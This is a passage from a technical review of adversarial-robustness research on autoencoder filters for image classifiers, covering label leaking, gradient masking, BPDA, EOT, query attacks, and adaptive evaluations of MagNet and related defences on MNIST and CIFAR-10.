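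Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this effect in an ImageNet classifier trained partly on FGSM images and called it label leaking. The classifier labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed by 8 levels out of 255. They attributed the higher accuracy on FGSM images to the one-step attack making such a simple and predictable change that the network learns to recognise it.

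The effect disappeared when they built the training and test images with a one-step attack that does not use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial images at the same perturbation size. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose patterns are more varied. They recommended against measuring robustness using FGSM with the true label, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

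*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same jump in accuracy without supplying the true label, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks rather than an effect of the true label. In the networks it examined, moving a small distance in the FGSM direction slightly lowered the loss, as it does with filter B. This explanation is partly compatible with the one based on the true label, because a well-trained network usually predicts the true label, so a perturbation built from its prediction leaks nearly the same information.

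A denoising autoencoder can learn to use this signal even though its loss does not involve labels. Its best output is an average of the clean digits that fit the input, so if the perturbation around an ambiguous stroke reveals that the digit was a 7, that average shifts towards typical 7s. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trains an autoencoder filter only on attacked images and replaces the true label in the FGSM formula to avoid leaking the label.

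How much leaking occurs on MNIST is uncertain. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images, and counted 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, a small number compared with the errors the attack caused. The Purdue system did slightly worse on attacked images than its classifier did on clean ones, so it does not show the obvious symptom of leaking, which is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. But a filter could use the leaked label on the hardest images and still score a little below clean accuracy overall.

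Kurakin and colleagues also tested one-step training against a stronger attack. Their network trained on one-step attacks kept 74.5% accuracy against a one-step attack at 8 levels, but 3.0% against an iterated version of the same attack. A network with no such training kept 1.8% against the iterated version.

### When the gradient is missing or misleading

The chain rule helps an attacker only if the filter's Jacobian can be computed and the gradient at a point reasonably predicts how the loss changes nearby. Some defences break one of these conditions, which makes gradient attacks fail. This is called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues point out that masking can stop an optimiser without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations, so an attacker who recovers the gradient some other way can still find them.

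Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three causes of masked gradients. Gradients are "shattered" when the defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or when numerical errors corrupt the calculation. They are "stochastic" when the defence makes random choices, so that the gradient differs each time it is calculated. They vanish or explode when the defence applies a network many times over, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the repetitions. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

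An ordinary DAE has none of these features by design, but numerical effects can still mask its gradients. The sigmoid at the end of Mahfuz and colleagues' filter has slope s(1 − s), where s is the output value. MNIST images are mostly black background, where the output is close to 0, and at an output of 0.001 the slope is about 0.001. Small slopes alone do not stop FGSM or PGD, which discard the overall size of the gradient, but combined with a very confident classifier they can make parts of the gradient exactly zero.

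Tramèr and colleagues found a case where numerical instability accounted for most of a defence's apparent strength. The defence combined several classifiers and had a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10. To compute the loss, its code passed each output through a sigmoid, took a logarithm, applied another normalisation and took a second logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and switched to the loss from the CW attack, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting every wrong label, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%.

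### BPDA: an approximate gradient for the backward pass

When a filter contains a step with no useful slope, the attacker can substitute one that has. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real filter forwards and a smooth stand-in backwards. A filter's output usually looks much like its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The Jacobian then drops out:

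∇ₓ J(θ, g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z J(θ, z, y), at z = g(x)

The attacker runs the current image through the filter, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to update the unfiltered image. This takes one line of code in a common toolbox that *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes.

The attacker has to run the real filter in the forward pass. Replacing it with the identity in both directions is the blind attack, which Athalye and colleagues found was either useless or many times weaker than BPDA. They used BPDA to attack PixelDefend, a filter that uses a generative model to move each image towards likely ones. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ruled out an attack through the filter because it would take too much computation. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%.

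The identity is a rough guess, and it fails on filter A from the four-pixel example. There the estimate is the classifier's own gradient, (3, −1, 1, −3), which produces the blind perturbation that filter A cancels. The classifier is linear, so the estimate is the same at every step and taking more steps doesn't help. On filter B the same estimate raises the score. The approximation assumes that g(x) is close to x, which is true for clean images but false for the changes that the filter removes. It works better on deep classifiers, because their gradient changes from point to point, and Athalye and colleagues found that the errors tend to average out if the attack takes more steps.

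It is therefore better to approximate as little as possible. Suppose filter A also rounds its output to the nearest tenth, which makes the exact gradient zero almost everywhere. If the attacker replaces only the rounding with the identity and keeps the true gradient of the averaging, the result is again (1, 1, −1, −1), and the attack succeeds above ε = 0.15. Rounding raises the required ε by 0.05, but an attacker who relied on the exact gradient would conclude that the system was unbreakable.

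Experiments on larger systems support this. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested BPDA on a defence that applies random image transformations. The attack trained a small network to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through that network. This was ineffective, and using the exact gradients of the differentiable transformations gave a stronger attack.

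BPDA is therefore unnecessary for an ordinary autoencoder filter, and the identity version may understate the danger. BPDA is appropriate for filters that round their code or output, such as the 16-level rounding defence tested in October 2026. It is also common when the exact gradient exists but takes a lot of compute or memory to calculate. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives this reason for using the identity on diffusion filters, which run a large network many times for each image and need a lot of memory to backpropagate through every run.

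Athalye and colleagues suggest another attack on filters that clean an image by running an optimisation loop. The attacker searches only among images that the filter would leave unchanged, and so does not need to differentiate through the loop.

### EOT: averaging over the filter's random choices

A variational autoencoder such as Luo and Pfister's reconstructs the same image slightly differently each time, and the gradient changes too. Each number in the code is a mean plus a spread times a random number, so once the random numbers are fixed, the filter is an ordinary differentiable function. But the attacker needs a perturbation that works for random numbers the defender has not drawn yet.

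Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make altered images and objects that still fool a classifier after changes of angle or viewpoint. For a random filter g_r, with r standing for its random choices, the attacker estimates

∇ₓ E_r[J(θ, g_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(θ, g_{rᵢ}(x), y)

by running the filter n times at each step and averaging the gradients. Each additional sample costs another pass through the whole system.

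The number of samples can be small. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that switches off units of a CIFAR-10 classifier at random, which its designers had tested only against a single-step gradient attack. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 per pixel, or 8 levels. Tramèr and colleagues needed more samples for a random classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defence drew ten random codes to classify an image, and they drew 100 while building the attack, which reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets.

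When a classifier is random, a single wrong answer may not show that an attack worked. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST target got the same unaltered image wrong 5% to 10% of the time by chance. Athalye and Carlini counted a targeted attack on a random pixel-replacement defence as successful only if it produced the chosen label at least 9 times out of 10, and it did so for 97% of images. That defence replaces pixels at random with their neighbours, a step with no useful slope, so their attack also needed BPDA. Attacking a filter that both rounds and randomises would need the two methods together.

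EOT may still understate what an attacker could achieve. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that EOT resembles an attack through a surrogate, because the attacker optimises against an average system but the test uses one random draw. In its experiments, the averaged gradient matched the gradient for a particular draw only slightly better than a gradient from a different draw did. Fixing the random numbers and attacking again can show how much of a filter's accuracy comes from this mismatch. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) did this for three random defences and found that the fixed versions were about as robust as the random ones.

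A plain DAE makes no random choices, and EOT adds nothing to an attack on it. Averaging identical gradients gives the same gradient.

### Attacks that only query the system

Some attacks estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different images and measuring how the output changes. For a single pixel, the attacker brightens it by h, darkens it by h, and divides the difference in loss by 2h. Repeating this for all 784 MNIST pixels takes 1,568 queries and gives an estimate of the whole gradient. The estimate is adaptive even if the attacker doesn't know there is a filter, because every query passes through it. On filter A, eight queries recover (1, 1, −1, −1) exactly.

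Carlini and colleagues list several methods of this kind. ZOO estimates the gradient numerically, much as described above, while NES is designed for a limited number of queries. SPSA can cope with loss surfaces that are hard to optimise, but it has many settings that are hard to tune. All three need the system's confidence scores. The Boundary Attack needs only the final label. It starts from an image the system already misclassifies and moves it along the decision boundary towards the original, keeping only changes that leave the label wrong. It can find perturbations about as small as those from the best gradient attacks, but it takes far more queries. Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for a query attack to use more than 100,000 queries.

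The size of h matters if the filter rounds. In the version of filter A that rounds to the nearest tenth, changing one pixel by less than 0.1 does not alter the output, so the estimated gradient is zero, which is the same misleading result as backpropagation. A larger h recovers the slope.

If the attacker has the DAE's weights, query attacks are slower and normally weaker than PGD through both networks. They are useful when the attacker can use the system but not inspect it, as an alternative to training a surrogate filter. They also help a defender who suspects gradient masking, because if they fool the system on images where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack has a fault.

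Query attacks are much less informative about random filters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that randomised defences resist query attacks well, and attributed this to random outputs making the attack's estimated directions unreliable. A query attack that fails on a variational autoencoder may therefore have failed because of noise in its measurements.

Recent evaluations of random defences use several of these methods. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) tests a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, averaging five gradients per step over 100 steps and five restarts, or 2,500 gradient calculations per image. This attack reduced accuracy from 86.81% on clean images to 76.10%. The paper also uses a query attack, perturbations from a surrogate model, and a standard set of attacks adapted to random defences. It cautions that stronger adaptive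 attacks may reduce accuracy further.

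## The same MNIST filters tested against blind and adaptive attackers

As early as 2014, researchers reported that an autoencoder filter protected an MNIST classifier against a blind attack, and they also reported the result of attacking the classifier through the filter. Later studies that ran both tests on MNIST reached different conclusions about whether a filter helps at all once the attacker knows about it.

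### Smaller distortions in 2014

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained four small classifiers and attacked each with a method that resembles the later CW attack. The attack minimises c times the length of the perturbation plus the loss for a chosen wrong label. They fixed c for each classifier so that at least 99% of the attacked images were misclassified. Since nearly every attack succeeds, the useful measurement is how much the attacker had to change the image, which they call the distortion and define as the mean squared change per pixel.

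Their filter had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units. They trained it, as the Purdue group did four years later, to restore attacked digits to the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. They tested it on images made to fool the classifier alone, then joined the filter and classifier into one network and attacked the combined network.

| Classifier | Errors under blind attack, no filter | Errors under blind attack, with filter | Distortion needed, classifier alone | Distortion needed, filter and classifier |
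|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| 200-200-10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| 400-10, autoencoder-based | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The filter removed nearly all the errors caused by the blind attack, but it made the classifiers easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. This informed attacker needed 41% to 60% less distortion than an attacker facing the same classifier without a filter. The filter weakened the convolutional network the most, turning it from the second hardest of the four classifiers to fool into the easiest.

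The filters also worked on perturbations from classifiers not used in their training. In the worst combination, 9.2% of the attacked images were still misclassified after filtering. This test is weaker than it seems because the attack is designed to find the smallest change that works, and such changes are fragile. Slightly blurring the attacked images, which requires no training, cut the 100-100-10 network's error rate from 99.9% to 43.5%.

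Gu and Rigazio suggest that the filter has extra blind spots because it is trained without regard to the classifier's task. They also tried a DAE trained only on random noise. At the lower of two noise levels, 4.9% to 11.5% of the attacked images were still misclassified after filtering, and the combined network was again easier to attack than the classifier alone. In that case they blamed imperfect training of the DAE.

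They concluded that the classifier itself should be trained to be insensitive to small changes. Their Deep Contractive Network does this by adding a penalty on each layer's Jacobian to the training loss. Depending on the classifier, this raised the distortion needed to fool the network by 8% to 27%, and it raised the error on clean digits by at most half a percentage point. The attack still fooled the network on every image, so the only gain is that the attack has to be more visible.

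### The Purdue group attacks its own filters

Mahfuz and colleagues repeated the two tests in 2021 on four defences, using three attacks. Their MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network. The first defence was the nearly linear DAE described earlier, with a code of 81 numbers, trained on CW, DeepFool and FGSM images computed from the classifier. The second was a compression autoencoder with a single layer of 81 units, trained only on clean digits. The third was a cascade of the two, and the fourth was the "hidden layer" defence, in which a retrained classifier takes the DAE's code directly as input.

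The table gives accuracy in per cent. The no-filter column shows the same figure for both attackers because there is no filter to adapt to.

| Attack | Attacker | No filter | DAE | Cascade | Hidden layer | Compression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.66 | 98.16 | 96.54 | 96.60 | 96.65 |
| CW | Blind | 1.08 | 97.62 | 96.09 | 95.74 | 94.58 |
| CW | Adaptive | 1.08 | 1.42 | 2.32 | 2.41 | 2.37 |
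| DeepFool | Blind | 1.09 | 97.51 | 96.01 | 95.80 | 93.97 |
| DeepFool | Adaptive | 1.09 | 1.40 | 2.27 | 2.32 | 2.39 |
| PGD | Blind | 97.42 | 97.95 | 96.46 | 96.47 | 96.16 |
| PGD | Adaptive | 97.42 | 53.46 | 29.07 | 16.33 | 91.87 |

The CW and DeepFool rows show the largest reversal. The DAE's accuracy falls from 97.62% to 1.42% when the CW attacker takes the filter into account, which is almost what the classifier scores without any filter. But neither attack has a fixed distortion budget, and any classifier fails if the attacker may change the image enough. The filter could have doubled or halved the distortion an attacker needs and still scored about 1.42%. Mahfuz and colleagues don't report the distortion, which would distinguish these cases. The two rows therefore show that the blind scores depended almost entirely on the attacker not knowing about the filter, but they don't show whether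 the filter helped or did harm.

The PGD rows can settle that, because PGD limits the size of the perturbation. Its Euclidean length over the whole image could be at most 0.25, and the attack took 60 steps of length 0.01. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.25 changes each one by only about 0.009, or roughly two grey levels out of 255. An FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.25 can be 28 times as long. The PGD attack reduced the accuracy of the classifier with no filter only from 98.66% to 97.42%.

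All four defences did worse than the classifier alone against the adaptive attacker. The DAE kept 53.46% accuracy, so its error rate was 18 times that of the classifier alone. The cascade kept 29.07% and the hidden-layer defence 16.33%. Compression alone did best, at 91.87%, but that was still 5.5 points below having no filter. These figures favour leaving the filter out for someone who expects informed attackers with this budget.

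The blind PGD test did not show this. The DAE scored half a point above the bare classifier, and the other defences were within 1.3 points of it, so the blind results alone would have suggested that the filters do no harm.

Another figure in the same experiment locates the weakness. When Mahfuz and colleagues took the PGD images computed through the DAE and gave them to the classifier without the DAE, accuracy was 98.62%, almost the same as on clean digits. The perturbations that broke the filtered system were harmless to the classifier on its own, so the attacker was exploiting a fault that the filter had introduced. (Mahfuz and colleagues use this mismatch to argue for choosing among several filters at random.)

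The MNIST table has no adaptive FGSM row, so it can't be compared directly with the 2018 FGSM results. It covers only one PGD budget, and all its accuracies are upper bounds. A stronger attack might lower the 97.42% a little, but it might also lower the filters' scores, and the gaps for the three defences that use the DAE are very large.

### How a filter can magnify a perturbation

A perturbation of length 0.25 rarely fools the classifier alone, but with the DAE in front, perturbations of that length fooled it on almost half the digits. Either the DAE lengthened the perturbation for many images, or its reconstructions lie much closer to the boundaries between digits than the originals do. The second explanation seems less likely to account for a gap this large, since the same classifier labels 98.16% of clean reconstructions correctly.

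The usual picture of a denoiser is that it shrinks noise, and for random noise this is right. Take a linear filter that minimises squared error on images with independent noise of variance σ² at each pixel. Along any of the main directions in which clean digits vary, with variance s, the best filter multiplies deviations from the average by

s / (s + σ²)

which is always below 1. The calculation assumes that the noise has nothing to do with the image. An adversarial perturbation does depend on the image and its label, and a filter that has learned to use that signal may make a large correction in response to a small pattern. Filter B in the four-pixel example magnified one pattern threefold in this way.

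This is an inference about the Purdue DAE, since Mahfuz and colleagues don't measure how much it magnifies anything. It fits the finding that the compression autoencoder, which wasn't trained on attacked images, was by far the most robust of the four. It fits less well with Gu and Rigazio's 2014 finding that a DAE trained on random noise also made the classifier easier to attack, but their filters weren't linear, so the formula doesn't strictly apply.

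Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, give a general version of the bound. If a linear filter W feeds a classifier C, and L is the largest factor by which C can magnify a change in its input, then the whole system magnifies a change by at most

L × ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W itself can do so. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the training images vary most, has ‖W‖ = 1 for Euclidean length. It can discard part of a perturbation but can never lengthen it. Nothing in the training of an ordinary DAE limits ‖W‖.

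In their MNIST experiments, Steunou and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together. They compared PCA with a sparse variant in which each component uses about 5% of the pixels, and retrained the same small network behind each. Under adaptive FGSM at ε = 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with PCA and above 95% with the sparse version. At ε = 0.2, it was near chance with PCA and around 70% with the sparse version. So two filters of the same size, with nearly the same accuracy on clean digits, can differ greatly in robustness to an adaptive attacker. They did not test a classifier without a filter, however, which means the results don't show whether either filter is better than none.

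### The same defences on clothing and photographs

On Mahfuz and colleagues' other two datasets, the filters still helped after the attacker adapted. These are the accuracies, in per cent, under the same PGD budget:

| Dataset | Attacker | No filter | DAE | Cascade | Hidden layer | Compression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Blind | 55.85 | 81.65 | 85.83 | 86.90 | 86.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adaptive | 55.85 | 63.46 | 73.72 | 70.26 | 77.46 |
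| CIFAR-10 | Blind | 39.47 | 85.92 | 83.89 | 82.15 | 83.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 39.47 | 57.00 | 61.97 | 55.29 | 57.30 |

The blind test still exaggerates the benefit. On CIFAR-10 the DAE adds 46 points against a blind attacker and 18 against an informed one. On Fashion-MNIST it adds 26 and 8. The DAE helps against an informed attacker on both datasets, whereas on MNIST it caused a large loss.

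One difference is how much accuracy the classifier loses without a filter. An attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.25 lowers it by about one point on MNIST, 35 on Fashion-MNIST and 51 on CIFAR-10. A filter therefore had almost no accuracy to recover on MNIST, and any new weakness it introduced would show up as a loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DAE had the same layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and still did worse on the digits (53.46%) than on the clothing (63.46%), although digits are the easier task. Mahfuz and colleagues don't discuss why.

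The defences show no such gains against the CW and DeepFool attacks. When adapted to each defence, these attacks cut accuracy to between 7% and 12% on both datasets. The size of the changes to the images is again not reported.

### A study that found gains on MNIST

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, reached a more favourable conclusion about MNIST filters, also using attacks that went through the filter. Their convolutional autoencoder shrinks the image with two pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, and then enlarges it again. They trained it to reconstruct images and placed it in front of LeNet-5, a small convolutional classifier. They give attack budgets in grey levels out of 255, so 20 is about 0.08 and 80 about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

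| Adaptive attack on MNIST | Budget | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.23% | 98.33% |
| FGSM | 20/255 | 69.94% | 88.98% |
| PGD | 20/255 | 30.63% | 71.24% |
| FGSM | 80/255 | 2.16% | 50.24% |
| PGD | 80/255 | 0.00% | 2.45% |
| CW | No fixed limit | 8.50% | 9.40% |
| DeepFool | No fixed limit | 0.88% | 37.67% |

The autoencoder more than doubles accuracy under PGD at a perturbation size of 20/255 and does not reduce accuracy on clean digits. At 80/255, the gain almost disappears.

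These results also include the adaptive FGSM test missing from the Purdue table. At a budget of 80/255, the filtered system keeps 50.24% accuracy under FGSM but only 2.45% under PGD, though both attacks take the filter into account. An evaluation that used only adaptive FGSM would have overstated the system's accuracy against PGD by about 48 points.

The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 5/255, accuracy rose from 2.58% to 5.14%, and at 10/255 from 0.19% to 0.55%.

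### Whether the gain comes from gradient masking

Kim and colleagues considered the possibility that the autoencoder only hides useful gradients. Their main argument against it relies on attacks computed on a surrogate model. These attacks do not need the target's gradients, so a defence that relies on hiding gradients should do badly against them. The team tried two kinds of surrogate, one with a different classifier design and one that copied the target's structure, including the autoencoder when the target had one.

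| Surrogate attack on MNIST, 80/255 | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, different design | 69.96% | 72.95% |
| PGD, different design | 65.64% | 81.39% |
| FGSM, same structure | 32.03% | 73.94% |
| PGD, same structure | 1.11% | 71.90% |

The autoencoder helped in every case. On the filtered system, the direct attack was also stronger than the surrogate attack, as expected when gradients are informative. PGD reduced accuracy to 2.45% when it used the real weights and to 71.90% when it used a surrogate.

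Their other argument comes from CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers with two methods they regard as gradient masking, one that applies a temperature to the output probabilities and one that flattens the probabilities of the wrong classes. Both methods failed against surrogate attacks when used alone, and both did better with an autoencoder in front. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the autoencoder contributes something different from masking.

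For MNIST, they concede that smaller input gradients with the autoencoder may have contributed to the gains under direct attack. As evidence, they point to attacks that leave the bare classifier at about 70% accuracy. The direct attack of that strength left the filtered system at about 89%, while the surrogate attack left it at only about 73%. But in their table, the average gradient size for MNIST rises from 0.00089 without the autoencoder to 0.0043 with it, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

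The DeepFool result is harder to reconcile with their view. Athalye and colleagues list an attack that has no distortion limit but fails to reach 100% success as a symptom of masked gradients. With the autoencoder in place, DeepFool left 37.67% of digits correctly labelled, against 0.88% without it. Any digit can be turned into another if the change is large enough, so the attack must have got stuck or stopped early. In the Purdue experiment, DeepFool ran for up to 50 iterations and left 1.40% correctly labelled. If the gradients through Kim and colleagues' autoencoder hindered DeepFool, they may have hindered PGD too, and the 71.24% could be too high.

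Passing the surrogate test doesn't rule out gradient masking either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise into the network. It shows none of the five symptoms in Athalye and colleagues' list, yet gets most of its apparent robustness from masking, which the researchers exposed with EOT. A plain autoencoder has no randomness, so the counterexample weakens the general argument more than it weakens the case for this filter.

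If the gain is real, Kim and colleagues think it comes from the features the autoencoder learns. It trains without labels, so its features should carry less of the class information that an attacker exploits. To test this they trained a single encoder to serve both a classifier and a decoder, with the total loss

L = L_ce + λ · L_rec

where L_ce is the classifier's cross-entropy, L_rec is the reconstruction error and λ sets the weight of reconstruction. Raising λ from 0 to 4 lifted accuracy under PGD at 20/255 from 28.78% to 39.86%, and values above 4 lowered it overall. At 50/255 the improvement was from 0.02% to 0.51%. The effect is in the direction they predicted, but it is a good deal smaller than the 41 points that the separate autoencoder added at 20/255.

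### Why the two MNIST studies may disagree

Neither paper tests Kim and colleagues' filter and the Purdue filter against the same attack on the same classifier, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference.

The difference in perturbation budget doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. Kim and colleagues' attacker could move every pixel by 20/255, which gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.2, about nine times the Purdue limit. Their filtered system still kept 71.24% accuracy, while the Purdue DAE kept 53.46%. The budget does affect how each filter compares with the unfiltered classifier, whose accuracy fell to 30.63% in the KAIST experiment and barely changed in the Purdue one.

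Training data is my best candidate in neither paper's words but the results lean that way.

The Purdue group trained its DAE on attacked images, which rewards large corrections to small patterns, while Kim and colleagues trained theirs only to reconstruct images. In the Purdue experiment, too, the autoencoder trained on clean digits held up best.

The filter's architecture may matter as much. Pooling merges neighbouring pixels, so some fine patterns can't get through the KAIST filter even if the attacker knows how it works, much as filter A blocked any pattern that cancelled within a pair. The Purdue DAE's fully connected layers don't have to merge neighbouring pixels, because they can give each pixel any weight.

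The two studies also limit the attacker differently. A per-pixel limit forces the attacker to spread small changes widely, and pooling suppresses many of them. A Euclidean limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on the few pixels that matter most, and pooling is less effective at suppressing such changes.

Finally, the attacks may differ in strength. The Purdue PGD attack used 60 steps, but Kim and colleagues don't report how many theirs used. The missing step count and the DeepFool result make their 71.24% the less reliable of the two figures.

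### Both outcomes in later work

Later evaluations have also found that some filters help and others do harm. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine CIFAR-10 defences that run an optimisation on each input, some to clean the image and some to adjust the model. All nine were less accurate under these attacks than originally reported. Four reduced an already robust classifier's accuracy under attack by 1.0 to 5.5 points. One cleaning method raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 33.7%, well below the 69.71% originally reported.

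Filters in current systems still do worse against an attacker who knows about them. *FlowPure* (2025) introduces a filter built on a newer kind of generative model. None of the filters tested in its experiments was good enough for practical use against a fully adaptive attacker. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression as the filter, accuracy on 60 shopping pages was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did.

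## MagNet, APE-GAN and Defense-GAN under adaptive attack

Three filters from 2017 and 2018 were more elaborate than a single denoising autoencoder. MagNet could reject suspicious images, and it chose its autoencoder at random. APE-GAN learned to produce images that a second network could not distinguish from clean ones. Defense-GAN replaced each image with the nearest one that a generative model could produce. The original papers reported high accuracy on MNIST for all three, but by 2019 other researchers had broken them by attacking the filter and the classifier together. Each attack had to overcome a different obstacle. Researchers still use MagNet as a baseline, although the networks are old and small.

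### MagNet's detectors and reformer

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet: A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, assume that clean images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, and that attacked images lie outside it. MagNet's detectors reject images far from the region, because these may contain no digit, yet the classifier would still have to label them. Its "reformer", an autoencoder filter, reconstructs the rest before they reach the classifier, because an image just outside the region may be readable but unlike those the classifier was trained on.

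Meng and Chen trained both parts on clean images only, so that the defence would not depend on a particular attack. A detector passes the image x through its autoencoder AE, measures the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST they used two detectors, one measuring the error as the sum of absolute pixel differences (the ℓ1 distance) and the other as the Euclidean distance (ℓ2). They set each threshold so that the detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images.

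On CIFAR-10, MagNet adds a second type of detector, which also uses the classifier. It compares the classifier's ten output probabilities for an image x with those for the autoencoder's reconstruction AE(x), and rejects the image if they differ too much. Reconstruction should barely change a clean image, so the two sets of probabilities should nearly match. The detector first divides the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40, because a very confident classifier would otherwise put almost all the probability on the same label both times and hide the difference.

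MagNet's networks are small even for this literature. The MNIST reformer has five convolutional layers with at most three filters each, or about 300 weights, compared with 485,000 in the 2018 Purdue filter. It also compresses images far less, since its narrowest layer holds 588 numbers for a 784-pixel image, while the Purdue filter's code has 64.

With MagNet in place, accuracy on clean MNIST digits fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%. Against ten attacks computed on the classifier alone, accuracy was above 99% for nine and 92.0% for the tenth, a version of the CW attack. A rejected image counts as a success for the defence, so 99% does not mean that the classifier read 99% of the attacked digits correctly. Six of the ten attacks were also weak, leaving the bare classifier with between 72% and 97% accuracy. The results against the three versions of CW are more impressive, because those attacks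 had reduced the bare classifier to 0%.

Meng and Chen also tried an adaptive attacker who had the reformer's weights, and accuracy fell to about zero. They did not expect any defence to do much better, since a filter and a classifier together are another imperfect classifier. They limited their claim to an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its weights. To make the weights hard to guess, they trained several autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling each other, and picked one at random for each session or image.

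MagNet tested random selection among eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with the detectors removed. Accuracy was between 0 and 0.1% when the defender used the same autoencoder as the attacker, and above 90% when the defender used a different one. Random selection gave about 81%, as expected, because the defender picks a different autoencoder seven times out of eight, and seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The result therefore depends on the attacker preparing for only one of the eight.

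### An attack on 32 surrogate filters

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted MagNet's assumption that the weights stay secret, whether or not that is realistic. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own as surrogates and looked for one perturbation that would get past all of them at once. The defender used 16 others. For a wrong label t that they had chosen in advance, the attack is

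minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · A(x′) + d · B(x′)

A(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

B(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Rⱼ is the j-th surrogate reformer, and Z(·) is the classifier's vector of logits. Dⱼ is the reconstruction error at the j-th surrogate detector, and τⱼ is that detector's threshold. The sum A falls as the logit for label t increases relative to the largest other logit on the reconstructed image, and stops falling once t leads by κ for every reformer. The sum B is zero when no surrogate detector would reject the image. The attack searches for the weights c and d that give the least distortion.

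Carlini and Wagner made two choices that help the perturbation transfer to autoencoders the attacker has never seen. They set κ to 1, so the wrong label must outscore the others by a margin. They also made the surrogate detectors stricter than the real ones, rejecting 1% of clean images where the defender rejects 0.1%, so an image that passes the surrogates is more likely to pass the real detectors.

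After 10,000 steps of gradient descent per image, the attack got past MagNet and produced the attacker's chosen label on 99% of MNIST images. The mean Euclidean distortion was 2.25, compared with 1.64 for the same classifier without MagNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image at a mean distortion of 0.45, compared with 0.30 without MagNet.

These results contradict the CIFAR-10 test with eight autoencoders, in which images made for one autoencoder rarely fooled another. Two differences between the attacks probably explain the contradiction. Meng and Chen's attacker worked on one autoencoder at a time and stopped as soon as the wrong label had the highest score. Images that only just cross a boundary tend not to fool a second model, as with DeepFool. A perturbation that fools 32 autoencoders has to exploit something they share, and networks trained on the same digits for the same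 task have much in common. The penalty for resemblance made the autoencoders different enough to defeat the weaker attack, but there is no evidence that it removed the weaknesses they share.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone claiming security against an attacker without the weights generate the test images on a copy of the defence. In the Purdue group's surrogate test, the attacker trained a new classifier but no filter, so even that attacker knew less than the one MagNet's designers assumed.

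### A blind attacker who changes fewer pixels

Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew that MagNet was in use. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can defeat MagNet without knowing about it. They generated their adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and changed how the attack measures distance.

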